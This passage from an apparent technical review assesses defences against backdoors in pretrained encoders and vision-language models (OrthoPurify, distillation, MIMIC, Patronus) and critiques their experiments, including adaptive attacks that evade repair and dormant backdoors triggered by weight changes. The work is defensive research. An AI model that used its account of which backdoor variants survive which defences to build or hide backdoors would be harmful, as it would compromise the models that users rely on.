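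| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions | 71.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions | 84.2 | 85.9 |

Yang and colleagues call the loss negligible and recommend the repair as a routine precaution. Three of the four scores rose, but question answering dropped by four points, which many developers would refuse to accept for a model that probably had no backdoor. The procedure also found "hijacked" directions in every clean model, so finding them is not evidence of a backdoor.

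They tested an attacker who expected the defence. During backdoor training, this attacker penalises any part of the update that lies outside the clean directions. The table shows the ASR (%) on LLaVA captions as the penalty grows.

| Strength of penalty | No repair | Threshold 50° | Threshold 30° | Threshold 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 15.6 | 0 |
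| 0.25 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The backdoor easily survives repair at the default threshold. Repair at 20 degrees removes it, and a stronger penalty destroys the backdoor even without repair. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attacker's strategy fails, but a defender cannot tell whether the attacker used it. They recommend the lowest threshold that preserves performance on clean data. They tested clean models only at 50 degrees, so the effect on them of always using 20 is unknown. In the adaptive tests with a working backdoor, the caption score after repair at 20 degrees was up to eight points lower than the unrepaired model's.

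Yang and colleagues also poisoned the repaired models again. OrthoPurify's models relearned the backdoor more slowly than pruned ones, which recovered a high ASR from as few as 50 poisoned examples. They took this as a sign that pruning only suppresses a backdoor. But the comparison doesn't include a clean adapter, which might also learn the backdoor from 50 examples.

In most of these experiments, the attacker supplies a finished model. The test closest to an inherited backdoor uses BadVision, an attack that poisons only the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA. The repair reduced the attack success rate from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with 2.7% for a clean model. But it requires the original CLIP weights, and a user who has those can replace the poisoned encoder with them instead.

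### Copying the abilities into a new encoder

A defender without a clean original can use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate the suspect model or a cleaned-up version of it (the teacher). The training images contain no trigger, so the hope is that the student learns the teacher's useful features without ever seeing its response to the trigger.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, compared ways of doing this for image encoders. The defender has 5% of the pretraining images, without labels. The best teacher was the suspect encoder after fine-tuning on those images. The best student was a new encoder that had already had some training on them, and the best training signal matched the regions of the image that the two networks respond to. Against BadEncoder, this combination cut the average ASR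 over three later tasks from 99% to 15%, while accuracy fell from 76% to 69%. (The paper's headline ASR of 27.5% seems to come from a weaker version, in which the student starts as a copy of the backdoored encoder.)

Most of this gain comes from the fine-tuning that produces the teacher. The fine-tuned teacher had an average ASR of 21.6% and an accuracy of 68.0%, so distillation lowered the ASR by only another six points. This agrees with other evidence that BadEncoder depends on the encoder staying frozen. Results also varied by dataset, and the ASR on house numbers was still 28.5%, although a clean encoder can also give a high rate there.

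Tests on three newer attacks gave a better idea of distillation's limits. It cut the ASR of CTRL from 44% to 10% and that of DRUPE from 77% to 11%. The ASR of BLTO, which optimises the trigger and the encoder's features together, only fell from 52% to 41%. Han and colleagues suggest that BLTO mixes the backdoor with features that the encoder also uses for clean images, so the student can't learn one without the other. The same overlap would defeat fine-pruning, and TransTroj creates it by design, since its triggered images imitate an ordinary class.

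*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts the student from random weights, so that it inherits nothing directly from the teacher. A student that learned only to match the teacher's output vectors and group similar images still had an ASR of 69%, although it had trained only on clean images. The paper's method, MIMIC, also trains the student to match the teacher's attention at every layer, with more weight on layers that contain more of the useful knowledge. It identifies these layers by estimating the mutual information between each layer and the final output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

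They prove that this quantity never falls from one layer to the next, and conclude that the useful features are mostly in the last layer. But the theorem would hold for any layered network and any inputs, so it cannot distinguish useful knowledge from a backdoor. In the experiments, the estimate distinguishes them by staying near zero on triggered images. These images all produce nearly the same output vector, so there is hardly any uncertainty about the output to reduce.

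The empirical results are better than the theory. With 2,000 clean images (4% of the pretraining data), MIMIC cut BadEncoder's average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 8.1%, while accuracy stayed at about 76%. Seven other methods left it between 14% and 78%. A clean encoder would have an ASR near 10% in the ten-class tasks, because this ASR includes images already in the target class. MIMIC still worked when a quarter of the defender's supposedly clean images contained the trigger.

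Two of the supporting tests are weak. The first is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains the encoder so that clean and poisoned knowledge have similar mutual information. Its ASR was only 33% before any defence and 12% after MIMIC, so the test is little evidence of how MIMIC would perform against a better adaptive attack. The second measures MIMIC's effect on a clean encoder. Han, Sun and colleagues report accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32%, which match their results for the backdoored encoder to the second decimal place. They probably copied the wrong column, so it is unknown how much accuracy a clean encoder loses.

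Both studies used small ResNets and small images, and MIMIC was tested against only two attacks, both with a white square as the trigger. The amount of clean data needed could also become a problem. For an encoder pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, 4% is about 50,000 images, and current encoders are pretrained on far larger datasets.

### Patronus: finding triggers and training against them

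If the defender can recover the triggers, ordinary training can remove the backdoor. LMSanitator recovers the vectors that triggers produce, but the user's fine-tuning shifts those vectors. *Patronus* instead looks for the trigger words, which fine-tuning does not change.

Patronus searches for triggers using the same contrastive loss that UOR attackers use to group texts by trigger, but it freezes the model's weights and changes the words instead. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement from the vocabulary would lower the loss most, and swaps it in. It then classifies a candidate word as a trigger if inserting it into a text produces a vector whose cosine similarity to the original text's vector is below 0.4, and if the vectors of different texts containing the word have a similarity above 0.9.

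Patronus's search found at least one trigger in all but one of 436 backdoored models of eight types, built with NeuBA and POR. It flagged none of 15 clean models, though that is a small sample. With the slower search settings, it recovered nearly all single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of triggers made of longer words. About half of the words it flagged were not triggers the attacker had planted, though they produced the same kind of output.

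The defender can then repair the model in two ways. In adversarial fine-tuning, the user adds the recovered triggers to their own labelled examples and keeps the correct labels. In adversarial pre-training, the defender repairs the encoder before any task by minimising

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{x}\mathrm{MSE}\big(M(x\oplus t),M(x)\big)+\lambda\sum_{t}\sum_{x}\mathrm{MSE}\big(M(x),M_{\text{frozen}}(x)\big).$$

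Here $M(x)$ is the encoder's vector for text $x$, $x\oplus t$ is the text with trigger $t$, and $M_{\text{frozen}}$ is an untouched copy of the suspect model. This objective is nearly the reverse of POR's, since it pulls the vectors of triggered texts back to those of their clean versions.

The table shows the ASR in per cent for a BERT with POR-2 after fine-tuning on four tasks.

| BERT model | Film reviews | Toxic posts | News topics | Yelp reviews |
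|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.0 | 30.9 | 5.6 | 12.1 |
| Backdoored, no defence | 99.6 | 100 | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 10.2 | 31.1 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| Adversarial pre-training | 9.0 | 45.6 | 3.5 | 8.2 |

Both repairs bring the attack success rate close to that of a clean model, except that adversarial pre-training leaves it about 15 points higher on toxic posts. Both change accuracy on clean texts by less than a point. In a plot of the model's vectors, triggered and clean texts still form separate groups after adversarial fine-tuning, and the classifier has merely learned the right labels for both. The groups merge after adversarial pre-training, which is therefore the better choice for a user who plans to reuse the encoder for another task. If the groups stay separate, a new classifier might again give all triggered texts one label.

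At a setting where the search had missed some triggers, the attack success rate still fell from between 62% and 100% to at most 8%, in line with clean models. This test is better evidence that missing some triggers does no harm than the paper's explanation, which is doubtful. The paper claims that all triggers lead to one shared region of the output space, so repairing the response to most of them also disables the rest. But the search relies on different triggers producing clearly different vectors.

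That test was part of an adaptive attack. The team tried attackers who trained against each of the three patterns the search looks for. Only a POR attacker who made the vectors of different triggers resemble one another kept a strong backdoor. Patronus still found about 92% of the triggers overall. This evaluation is more thorough than the adaptive tests of the other methods, but every attacker started from NeuBA or POR, and most of the experiments used encoders with ordinary word triggers. The team also repaired a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, though only for classification. The team discusses triggers based on writing style but does not test them. It argues that rewritten texts look so alike that a simple filter would catch them, but such a filter would not change the weights.

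### Purifying a checkpoint with a dormant backdoor

None of these studies includes a dormant backdoor, and the methods would probably behave differently on one. Patronus searches for words that already change the encoder's output, so it would find nothing in a released model whose backdoor is still dormant. Fine-pruning might even activate the backdoor, because it deletes neurons and so changes the weights. The FAB models of Gloaguen and colleagues began to misbehave after rounding or added noise changed their weights.

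Distillation into a student with random weights looks like the most promising option. A dormant backdoor depends on the model's exact weights, and nothing steers a student that copies only the teacher's behaviour toward the same weights. OrthoPurify and Fine-purifying might also work if the defender has the original model, because they examine changes to the weights and don't need the backdoor to be active. For the other methods, it is safer to fine-tune first and purify the finished system, because the backdoor is then active and the repair can target it.
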